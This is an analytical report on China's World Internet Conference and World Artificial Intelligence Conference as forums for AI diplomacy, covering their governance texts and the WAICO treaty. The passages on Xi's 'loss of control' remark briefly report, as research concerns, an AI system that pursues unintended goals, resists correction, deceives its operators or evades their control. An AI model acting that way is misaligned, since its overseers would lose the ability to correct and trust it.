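# The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai: China's Two Forums for AI Diplomacy

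## Who runs the two conferences and who attends them

China hosts two large international conferences a year, where it sets out how it thinks the world should govern artificial intelligence. The World Internet Conference (WIC) has held its main annual meeting, the Wuzhen Summit, in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, since 2014. It began as a conference about the internet, but AI is now central to its programme. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which is both a conference and a trade exhibition, has met in Shanghai since 2018. Since 2024 it has included a diplomatic meeting, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. In 2026 WAIC ran from 17 to 20 July and the Wuzhen Summit from 2 to 5 November.

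It is not obvious why one government needs two such forums. They may cover different subjects, be aimed at different partners or belong to different parts of the Chinese state, or they may overlap.

The two conferences have similar stated principles because both draw on the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced it in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative calls for AI that serves people and stays under human control, and for testing that matches the level of risk. It holds that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that hold back the progress of others. It also calls for a larger voice for developing countries and supports talks within the United Nations on an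 international institution to govern AI. Later Chinese texts on AI governance cite the initiative as their basis.

### The regulator with two names

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, is the agency that matters most to the comparison. It began in 2011 as an office within the government's information department. In 2014 the leadership made it the working office of a new Party group on cybersecurity, which the Party raised to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in 2018. The institution therefore has two names. It uses its state name when it writes binding rules, licenses services and punishes companies. As the commission's office, it uses its Party name and answers to the Party's Central Committee. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Publicity Department, which is responsible for propaganda.

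The CAC has considerable power over AI within China. A company needs its approval to release a large language model to the Chinese public, and the review covers how the model handles political questions. A technology company that accepts an invitation from the CAC is therefore dealing with both its regulator and an office of the ruling party.

### How the Wuzhen conference became an organisation

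The CAC and the Zhejiang provincial government launched the WIC together in 2014, and the first meeting went badly. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and Party language, later recounted that someone slipped a draft declaration under the doors of the guests' hotel rooms shortly before midnight. It called for "respect for the cyber sovereignty of all nations". Cyber sovereignty is the doctrine that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it chooses. Most Western governments instead prefer the multi-stakeholder model, in which engineers, companies and civil society share decisions with governments. Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body* (2022), by the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis, reports that few guests signed. The organisers did not mention the text on the closing day.

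The draft lapsed, but Xi defended the doctrine of cyber sovereignty in person at Wuzhen in 2015. Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's current director, again called for full respect for each country's cyber sovereignty in a speech on 3 November 2026. Lu (2026) reported the speech for a Zhejiang news site in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会主论坛举行 庄荣文作主题发言 刘捷发言*.

The early summits also restricted who could attend, and in 2015 the organisers refused entry to reporters from some American outlets, including *The New York Times*. Reporters Without Borders called for a boycott, and Amnesty International urged technology companies to stay away. The companies ignored the appeal, and the heads of Apple and Google both attended in 2017. Writing for Brookings in 2022, Komaitis described civil society as "neither invited nor welcome". That now looks too sweeping, since the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva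 Internet Platform both sent representatives to a forum at the 2026 summit. But neither is a campaigning group like those that called for the boycotts.

On 12 July 2022 the conference became a standing organisation, also called the World Internet Conference, with its headquarters in Beijing. Its own profile, World Internet Conference (2024), names six initiators:

- the GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators
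- CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team
- CNNIC, the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the country's domain-name registry
- Alibaba
- Tencent
- Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with provincial backing

Two of the six, CNCERT and CNNIC, answer to the CAC. Alibaba and Tencent are private companies that the CAC regulates. The GSMA is the only one of the six from outside China.

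The organisation's three main organs are a General Assembly of members, a Council and a Secretariat. The General Assembly is the supreme body, but it meets only once every five years, so in practice the Council runs the organisation and makes the decisions. The Secretariat does the daily work. At its session in Wuzhen in November 2025, the Council adopted the annual work report, set up new committees on e-commerce and on digitising cultural heritage, added leaders to its existing AI committee and approved a list of proposed new members (China Daily, 2025).

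Membership of the WIC has grown steadily. State media reported more than 100 members from nearly 20 countries at the founding. By mid-2024 there were nearly 140 from around 30 countries, according to a notice for prospective members, World Internet Conference (2024). The organisation's profile gives an undated count of 190 from around 40 countries, but the page dates from after the November 2024 meeting because it mentions eleven years of summits. Organisations, non-profit institutions and individuals can all apply. One class of membership is for small and medium-sized companies in developing countries other than China, which suggests the WIC hopes to recruit there.

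The WIC is in substance an international membership association with its seat in Beijing. It has no membership class for states, and its decisions bind no government. It calls itself an international organisation, but it is not a body created by treaty between governments, which is what that term usually means in international law. Its profile cites no treaty, nor any law under which it is registered. Shanghai's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty body, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026.

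### How far the CAC still runs it

On paper, the CAC has stepped back and is not among the bodies listed for the 2026 summit. Xinhuanet's announcement, *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会将于11月2日至5日举行* (2026), lists the WIC as organiser and the Zhejiang government as the body that stages the event, with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the GSMA as supporters.

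In July 2022, days after the WIC was founded, Bandurski predicted in the China Media Project article that its secretariat would "in all likelihood" operate from directly within the CAC. He expected the WIC to be independent in name but in fact part of the Party's external propaganda apparatus, with committees full of "unwitting foreign faces".

Much of what has happened since fits the prediction. Zhuang, the CAC's director, chairs the WIC and presided over its Council session in November 2025. Four of the CAC's deputy directors attended the WIC's New Year reception that December (China Daily, 2025). Ren Xianliang, who was still the WIC's secretary-general at the 2026 summit, is a former deputy director of the CAC. The CAC also still acts at Wuzhen in its own name. On 4 November 2026, it and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted a forum there on cyberspace cooperation. Some 120 people took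 part, according to *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会全球治理倡议网络空间合作论坛举行* (Li, 2026). The speakers included a CAC deputy director, a minister from Cape Verde and a senior communications official from Tajikistan. The forum ended with a chair's statement, a summary in the host's name that does not by itself bind those who attended.

All of this shows that the CAC leads the WIC, but Bandurski's prediction was about who employs the secretariat's staff and whose offices they work from. That prediction is plausible, but the public evidence does not prove it.

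The World Internet Conference does have prominent foreigners among its leaders and advisers. China Daily (2023) lists Francis Gurry, a former head of WIPO, as vice-chair. The advisers include Jun Murai, Kilnam Chon and Louis Pouzin, whom the list credits as fathers of the Japanese, South Korean and French internet. Another adviser is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. It is harder to accept that the foreigners are "unwitting". People with careers like these can hardly have missed who chairs the organisation, and it seems likelier that they think the access is worth having.

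### Shanghai's many hosts

Several central ministries and national scientific bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, host the WAIC jointly with the Shanghai city government. The hosts have changed. In 2023 they included the CAC but not the foreign ministry, while a trade listing for the 2026 edition includes both.

A trade listing is weaker evidence than an official programme, but the foreign ministry's arrival makes sense, since a conference that added a diplomatic meeting in 2024 would need diplomats to run it. If the listing is also right about the CAC, the agency whose director chairs the WIC is a host in Shanghai too, so the two conferences' sponsors overlap. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a regular host in Shanghai, was also the CAC's partner for the November forum in Wuzhen.

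The CAC has a role in both conferences, so they do not divide neatly by ministry. Its position is stronger at Wuzhen, where its director presides over the organisation. In Shanghai it is one of many hosts, alongside a foreign ministry with a better claim to speak for China abroad.

The local government involved in each event also has its own reasons for taking part. According to Lu, Zhejiang's governor, Liu Jie, spent much of his speech at the 2026 Wuzhen Summit on the province's AI models and open-source developers. China may have two conferences partly because neighbouring Zhejiang and Shanghai each want one, and not only because of national strategy.

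### The audiences of 2026

Most of the published attendance figures for the two conferences are not easy to compare. The Wuzhen figures come from Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). The counts of officials and speakers in Shanghai come from the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), while the totals for visits and purchases are those reported for the whole event.

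| | Wuzhen Summit, 2–5 November 2026 | WAIC, Shanghai, 17–20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited participants | About 1,800 guests | 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers |
| Geographical spread | Guests from 138 countries and regions | Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations |
| Senior foreign officials | Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries | No comparable figure |
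| Visits | No comparable figure | Over 400,000 |
| Intended purchases | No comparable figure | 20.36 billion yuan |

Wuzhen's figure of 138 in the second row counts the countries and regions that guests came from, so it does not show that Wuzhen drew more countries than Shanghai. An engineer from Ghana would add Ghana to the count even if its government had sent no one. "Countries and regions" also includes places that China does not regard as states, such as Hong Kong.

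Shanghai's figure of 102 counts official delegations, which is a stricter test, but it combines countries and international organisations. The number of governments must therefore be lower than 102, though the published figure does not show by how much. It would be about 90 if a dozen UN agencies and regional bodies sent delegations, or about 70 if thirty did.

The closest figure to a count of governments at Wuzhen is the nearly 20 countries that had officials of ministerial level there. It isn't directly comparable with Shanghai's 102 either, because it leaves out governments that sent only more junior officials. The numbers support a rough judgement that Shanghai very probably had more governments present in an official capacity, while Wuzhen had individuals from a wide range of countries and a small ministerial meeting.

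Shanghai's attendance figure counts visits, so someone who comes on all four days can count four times. The figure for intended purchases records statements of interest, some of which will never become orders. Even so, Shanghai's 400,000 visits represent a different kind of audience from Wuzhen's 1,800 guests. Wuzhen also has an exhibition, the Light of Internet Expo, but the summit itself is by invitation only.

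The organisers have not published complete lists of the governments that accept those invitations, so Yang (2024), in *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty*, used official websites and press reports to identify the governments that regularly took part in the first decade. Most belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mainly developing countries that dates from the Cold War, and most take part in the Belt and Road. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the security grouping in which China and Russia are the largest powers, have attended most consistently. The major Western governments, above all the United States, have maintained what Yang calls a de facto boycott.

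Yang suggests that the conference has helped China build support at the United Nations. In 2018 the General Assembly voted to set up a working group, open to all members, on how states should behave in cyberspace, an outcome that China wanted. Of the 119 countries that voted in favour, 52 are frequent guests at Wuzhen. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because governments that already disliked the American-led order had reason both to go to Wuzhen and to vote for the resolution. Yang acknowledges that the study does not measure the conference's effect on those who attend.

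The Western absence is also only partial. Switzerland and South Korea are on Yang's list of regulars. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) reported that Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, praised the summit at its opening in November 2026 as an example of common governance. American companies have not followed Washington's example. IBM and AMD were among the 15 firms that received the WIC's award for distinguished contributions that week.

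## What the World Internet Conference has done on AI

The Wuzhen conference showcased AI for several years before it issued anything on how to govern it. At a three-hour session in 2017, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng appeared with the heads of half a dozen Chinese start-ups. They praised the government's plan for the industry, then touched a screen together to set off a light show. *China's World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018), published by DigiChina, a research project on Chinese technology policy, called the display "a bit of hype".

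The WIC took up AI governance in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. It convened a working group on AI in Beijing on 30 August, and nearly 40 scholars and specialists came to the first meeting, according to China Daily's *WIC establishes working group to promote AI development* (2023). The group's task was to finish a report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) in time for the November summit. Experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, presented an outline of the report that day.

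### The texts of 2023 and 2024

On 9 November 2023 the WIC released *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence Research Report and Consensus*, which consists of a report and a short statement of principles, the consensus. The report reviews what governments and international bodies have done about generative AI and describes its use in 14 industries. The listed contributors include staff of CAICT, the security company 360, the payments company Ant Group and the model developer Zhipu. The list also includes some foreign connections, such as the Chinese arm of the British chip designer Arm and a member of a focus group at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency.

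The World Internet Conference's *Consensus on Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls for systems that are reliable, controllable and explainable, protect data, and make clear who is responsible for them. It also calls for them to reflect human values and run on greener energy. Few governments or AI companies would object to principles this general.

The consensus carries the working group's name. *Developing tools for responsible application of gen AI* (2024), a workshop description for the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, credits the consensus's release to representatives of international organisations, companies, research institutes and "other parties". It does not mention governments.

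The 2024 summit put "AI-for-Good" in its official theme. On 22 November, the day it closed, 15 Chinese universities and institutes launched a more political report. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), written with CAICT, China's main police university and others, lists national sovereignty first among both its ten issues and its principles. This applies the old Wuzhen doctrine on the internet to AI. The report also criticises some countries for seeking to "draw ideological lines, build exclusive blocs", and it does not cover military AI. It was issued in the names of the 15 institutions, not the WIC's, so it is better evidence of what Chinese policy researchers think than of anything the WIC's foreign members have accepted.

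### The Specialized Committee on AI

In 2024 the WIC set up the Specialized Committee on AI, its first permanent body of this kind. The chief chair is Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab. Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab are two of the WIC's six initiators. By November 2025 the committee had more than 190 experts (China Daily, 2025).

Many of the vice-chairs come from companies. Victor Hou is chief technology officer for Greater China at Cisco, the American network-equipment maker, and Robert Wang is chief operating officer of the social media platform Weibo. Representatives of 360, Ant Group, the technology news site TMTpost and Keeson, a Zhejiang company best known for adjustable beds, joined at the 2025 meeting. All four companies are WIC members, and Keeson's inclusion suggests that a vice-chair's seat is partly a benefit of membership.

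The committee works through three programmes, each with a Chinese lead. Wei Kai of CAICT, who was also in the 2023 working group, runs the standards programme with John Higgins, a former head of the European technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs the safety and governance programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Sun Maosong of Tsinghua University runs the industry programme.

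The safety programme has the clearest product. On 8 November 2025 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a report called *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*. By the account in China Daily (2025), it argues that AI governance is breaking into separate pieces and sets out four difficulties:

- preventing and responding to global safety and security risks
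- allowing for countries' different capacities and needs
- getting many kinds of participants to act together
- overcoming interference from geopolitics and ideology

It proposes a global system centred on the United Nations, with coordinated responses to risk, help for countries that lack expertise, better scientific assessment, and stronger "compliance review and oversight". The last item goes beyond the 2023 consensus because it implies that someone would check what states or companies do. China Daily's summary does not specify who.

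The Chinese government also wants a system centred on the UN. This agreement doesn't show that the report is a government paper, since many people outside China favour a UN role and a Cambridge academic can reach the same conclusion independently. The organisers' statement that experts "unanimously" praised the report is very weak evidence of its quality.

The other two programmes have produced fewer public results. China Daily credits the committee with three research outcomes in 2025 but does not name them. It also describes more than ten meetings, on subjects including progress in global AI standardisation and the use of AI in science and healthcare, but mentions no standard that the committee has written. Higgins has since given a World Internet Conference lecture calling for coordinated standard-setting and for rules that combine flexible guidance with enforceable requirements. The technical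 standards that companies follow come mostly from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, so the standards programme's realistic role may be to prepare positions to take to those bodies.

### Hong Kong, April 2026

The WIC also holds an Asia-Pacific Summit in Hong Kong. The 2026 summit had two forums on AI, both on 14 April. The committee ran the AI for Better Life Forum, for an audience of nearly 100. Hou moderated the main speeches, and a deputy minister from Uzbekistan and Wu Dong, the CAC's chief engineer, gave remarks, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Executives from JD.com, Tesla and PDD, the owner of the shopping app Temu, then presented their companies' uses of AI.

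The other forum dealt with AI security. China Daily (2026) reported that its organisers included CNCERT, which answers to the CAC. Wu also attended, alongside Francis Gurry, the WIC's vice-chair.

The WIC's Think Tank Cooperation Program, a network of around 60 institutes that dates from the 2024 Wuzhen Summit, also released eight reports at the committee's forum. All eight came from mainland Chinese or Macao institutions. *WIC Think Tank Cooperation Program releases research outcomes at 2026 Asia-Pacific Summit* (2026), a China Daily item republished by BCCCI, summarises them. Renmin University's law school studied the labelling of AI-generated content and the duties of platforms. Wuhan and Xinjiang universities compared AI legislation in the United States, the European Union and China. China Telecom argued that AI testing now influences both competition and regulation. Two further reports,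 from Nankai University and a Macao association, covered the use of AI in government.

The remaining three matter more because they made the case that the WIC would take up in November. *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide* (2026), by a team from Zhejiang University, and a paper from Zhejiang Lab both discussed the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not, and proposed shared infrastructure or public goods as the remedy. ModelScope's *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026) presented open-source communities as the main channel through which AI spreads globally. ModelScope is itself such a community, which Alibaba helped to found, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

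### The open AI initiative of November 2026

The theme of the 2026 Wuzhen Summit was open source. The organisers use "open-source AI" loosely to mean models that developers publish for others to download, run and adapt. Developers of closed models keep them on their own computers and charge for access.

Two high-level events at the summit dealt with AI. The ministerial meeting was about "people-centered" AI development. Science and Technology Daily reports that participants exchanged views on cooperation and governance, but it does not mention a joint statement. At the Wuzhen Dialogue on AI, heads of technology companies and developers of open models discussed open source, security and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks.

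The dialogue formed part of the summit's main forum, where on 4 November the organisers released the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. It contains 18 proposals under four headings:

- advancing openness and development
- safeguarding security and trustworthiness
- participating in dialogue and governance
- upholding mutual benefit and inclusiveness

*乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026), a Cailian Press brief relayed from state television, gives the reasoning behind them. Computing power, data and skilled people matter more and more to AI but are concentrated in few hands. Only a minority of countries and companies can develop large general-purpose models or put them to use, which may create a new digital divide. The initiative therefore urges countries to build and share pools of computing power and high-quality datasets. It also proposes a seed fund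 for open-source projects and support for Global South countries that want to develop local versions of open models.

The same evening, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a political commentary titled *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026). It accuses certain countries of "technological hegemony" for trying to monopolise advanced chips, data and computing power, and criticises companies whose terms of service exclude users in whole regions. The commentary names no country or company, but the obvious target is the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips.

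Openness suits China's companies. According to Economic Daily's *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026), users around the world have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. Alibaba's Qwen models account for over 4 billion of those downloads, and the company's chairman, Joe Tsai, told the summit that only open source can make AI widespread. Openness can also benefit poorer countries. Xinhua gives the example of Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, who built a system on Qwen that advises farmers in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled those languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt.

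It is harder to reconcile openness with the initiative's heading on security. A developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published, and users can strip out the safeguards. Wang Jian acknowledged this tension at Wuzhen, warning that open source does not mean an absence of boundaries. Zeng Yi said that today's models are prone to harmful outputs and to drifting from what people intend, and that developing countries should set up risk assessment even if they have little computing power. That is sensible advice, though a country with few specialists would struggle to test a model made elsewhere.

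As far as the public accounts show, the initiative commits no government or company to anything. State media present it as an outcome document of the summit, which makes it the organisers' text, and the accounts of its release name no signatories. Cailian's brief gives no amount, donor or manager for the seed fund. An earlier Wuzhen initiative, on the digital economy, had stronger backing. Representatives of Egypt, Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates publicly endorsed it there in 2017, though DigiChina thought the document vague. The organisers could have sought similar endorsements from the ministers at the 2026 summit, but either they did not ask or they have not announced the answers.

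The cyberspace authorities in Shanghai, which hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, nevertheless publicised the WIC text. On 9 November their social media account posted an illustrated guide to its 18 proposals, *一图读懂｜全球AI如何"开源开放* (2026).

### Platform or endorsement

The organisers describe the summit as a "comprehensive platform" for cooperation on internet development and digital governance, in China Daily's words. Some remarks at the 2026 opening support that description. Spain's Yolanda Díaz said that "what we want is open-source and inclusive AI". Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, asked participants to turn openness from a principle into results. Both spoke on 3 November, the day before the initiative came out, so neither was endorsing it. Li's department also supports the summit, so he could be expected to speak well of it.

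Critics object that guests like these lend credibility to a state agenda, whatever they say. Bandurski's remark about "unwitting foreign faces" was an early version of this charge, and the 2026 coverage gives it some support. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes visitors from The Gambia and the International Telecommunication Union, among others, praising China's advances and the value of the event. The newspaper could not have printed a guest's criticism of Chinese censorship, so the praise shows what the organisers wanted from their guests but is poor evidence of what the guests thought.

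Foreign participants can have their own good reasons to attend. DigiChina found in 2018 that a closed session on cybersecurity policy was among the more useful parts of the summit because a senior CAC official listened to foreign companies' complaints. Such access can help a company like Cisco, whose products are subject to Chinese security rules. The committee also gives safety researchers a way to put arguments to Chinese institutions that are otherwise hard to reach.

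DigiChina concluded in 2018 that the conference did not live up to its name. It was mainly a platform for Beijing and like-minded governments, and supporters of rival models of internet governance hardly engaged with each other. Some of this is out of date. The European Commission then sent mid-level officials to take notes, but in 2026 a deputy prime minister from an EU country spoke at the opening. The WIC also now has a standing committee in which foreign experts co-lead two programmes.

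The trend among companies is less flattering. The heads of Apple, Google and Cisco all came in 2017, but the company executives whom Economic Daily quotes from the 2026 summit are all Chinese. The complaint about debate also still applies. A Spanish minister, a UN official and Alibaba can readily agree on open source, but the guests in 2014 were divided over how far a state may control what its people see and say online. That question now applies to AI models too, since the CAC, for example, reviews them before their release, yet none of the initiative's four headings is about freedom of expression.

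## What Shanghai has produced: declarations, action plans and a treaty organisation

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) began as part of China's domestic industrial policy. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces it to the national AI plan of 2017. Under its own AI plan for 2019–2021, the Shanghai government used the conference to attract innovators and investment to the city. Its diplomatic texts date from 2024, when the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance was added to the programme. The conference has since produced four main policy texts, none of which binds a foreign government, and one treaty.

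### The Shanghai Declaration of 2024

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance came out on 4 July 2024. It has five headings: promoting AI development, maintaining safety, developing a system of governance, strengthening public participation and literacy, and improving quality of life. It calls for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also supports the United Nations as the main channel for global governance and calls for developing countries to have a larger voice.

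Thome writes that "signatories" agreed to these aims, which would make the declaration an agreement between states, but there is no good evidence that any state signed it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) reports only that the conference "issued" the declaration, and names no signatories. The ministry would have had good reason to name them, as it did two years later when governments signed a treaty in Shanghai. The foreign guests it listed in 2024 were the president of Brazil's supreme court, the head of the New Development Bank and the head of the UN's industrial development agency, none of whom would normally sign for a government. The confusion may come from the declaration's use of the first person plural, as if a group of states were speaking.

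Li Qiang, China's premier, opened the 2024 conference with a speech that went further than the declaration by calling for "an international mechanism with universal participation", though he did not describe it. He also argued for free trade in equipment, an indirect criticism of American controls on chip exports.

### The action plan of 2025

China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, at the opening of that year's WAIC. Its 13 points address many of the same topics as the declaration but give more attention to how to achieve the goals. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists measures such as cross-border research, technology transfer, closer alignment of countries' regulations and wider use of AI across industries.

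In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) presents the plan as a move from broad principles to practical cooperation. Xiao Qian is vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the article appeared on CGTN, the state's international broadcaster. The plan does cover practical subjects, but it sets no deadlines and commits no money, so a government could welcome all 13 points without acting on any of them.

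At the same opening, organisers also announced the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University in Shanghai, which works on training and policy coordination, and Mazu, a Chinese AI system that warns of storms and other natural hazards. Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which turned out to be the most important announcement of the conference.

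### The two texts of July 2026

The 2026 conference ended with a chair's statement of 15 points, printed in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Much of it is about economic development, including the supply of data, clean energy for computing centres and the effect of AI on jobs. Four consecutive points deal with risk:

- Governments should develop laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".
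- Leading AI companies should be prudent in research, give large language models the "necessary guardrails" and deploy their most advanced models safely.
- AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, need clear limits on what they may decide, and people must be able to trace what they did.
- Countries should act together against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, and set up crisis mechanisms on a global scale.

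Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already made the demand for human control in 2023. The statement links its demand on companies to the danger that advances in frontier AI could threaten the systems behind finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. However, it does not define a leading company or a necessary guardrail, or give anyone the job of checking compliance, so most large developers could reasonably claim to comply already.

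The request will mean little unless it also applies to Chinese companies. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference and described it as the world's largest open-source model. Users can remove its safeguards, as they can with other open models. The chair's statement encourages open source "in a responsible manner" and asks governments to respect companies' choices, but it does not explain what responsible release would involve.

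The text is a chair's statement, so it has little legal force. It records no vote and has no signatures. This form is convenient for a host because a joint declaration would have required governments to negotiate the wording, and some might have objected to the passages on trade, which support stable AI supply chains and fair competition for companies from every country.

The other text is an action plan on AI cooperation, which the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued with other government departments on 17 July. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), it covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power, open-source development and digital skills. In it, the departments encourage countries to build open-source communities together and promise more support for training in developing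 countries. The plan cannot bind other countries, but the departments behind it can direct Chinese projects abroad, so it is more likely than the chair's statement to lead to spending.

| Text | Risk and human control | Aid to developing countries | Role of the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | Systems that people can review, monitor and trace, under human supervision | A larger voice in governance and help with building capacity | Main channel for governance |
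| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Risk assessment, testing and tiered rules | Technology transfer, infrastructure and training | Main channel, with support for a UN scientific panel and dialogue |
| Chair's statement, 2026 | Permanent human control, company guardrails and limits on agents | Cooperation based on countries' "real needs", under a UN resolution on capacity building | Central role, with support for the same panel and dialogue |
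| NDRC action plan, 2026 | A "secure, and well-governed" open-source ecosystem | More support for digital and AI skills | Not mentioned in China Daily's account |

The three diplomatic texts barely differ on the UN. They differ more on risk, where the 2026 statement is the most specific.

### Xi's speech

Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time in 2026 and gave the keynote speech on 17 July. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported for the Associated Press that he objected to "overstretching" national security in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls. He also made three offers to developing countries:

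- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over the next five years
- centres for applying AI, set up with regional organisations such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- access to the Mazu warning system for 30 countries

The training offer is a modest 1,000 places a year, or about eight per country if China spread them evenly over some 130 developing countries. Training eight officials could still matter to a small government that has no AI specialists. The centres could prove more valuable, but that depends on their budgets and computing power, neither of which appears in the accounts of the speech.

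AI safety researchers paid more attention to Xi's reference to "loss of control" (失控) over AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin calls this his first known mention of such risks specific to AI. He had raised them at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but in relation to future technologies in general.

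Arcesati is cautious about what the phrase shows. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", by which they can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. Many Western safety researchers have a quite different concern, that a very capable system could pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist correction. Arcesati does see one hint of that concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

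In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group gives the change somewhat more weight. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, but Xi gave it a prominent place and asked for an early-warning system. Lu thinks Chinese officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and now have more reason to address it. She leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic.

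Arcesati's caution seems right, because the speech fits both readings. China's domestic rules would be better evidence. Lu notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models and focuses on their applications. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. If the new rules require tests of whether a model can deceive its operators or evade their control, Xi's phrase will look more significant than if they mainly cover political content and leaks of technology.

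### From a proposal to a treaty

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) went from Li Qiang's proposal to a signed agreement in a year. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea in November 2025. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations and inviting others to join, according to CGAIG's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

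Wang Yi, the foreign minister, signed the founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed and became founding members. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a senior Kremlin official. These representatives had the authority to sign for their governments, unlike the guests the ministry named in 2024.

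The founding members include ten African countries, twelve Asian ones, and Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brazil and Indonesia are probably the most valuable recruits for China. Both are large democracies with good relations with the West, so their membership makes it harder to dismiss WAICO as a group of China's political allies.

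Eight more countries signed at the end of July. CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, one more than the earlier 29 plus these eight. The July figure of 29 may have left out China, since Ng and Chan write that those countries signed "with China".

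None of the countries named in these accounts belongs to the G7 or the European Union. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which coordinates AI supply chains with partners including Japan, Britain, Australia and India. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. But Li proposed WAICO in July 2025, before Pax Silica began late that year, so the dates don't suggest that it originated as a response. Competition with Pax Silica may still have given China a reason to hurry.

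### What WAICO is, and when it will exist

WAICO is an independent organisation of governments outside the UN system, although its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open source. The chair's statement puts more emphasis on helping the Global South catch up.

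The statement also calls WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organisation on AI. The claim is defensible if it means a separate body with its own treaty. Governments had already worked together in the Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020, but that is now part of the OECD.

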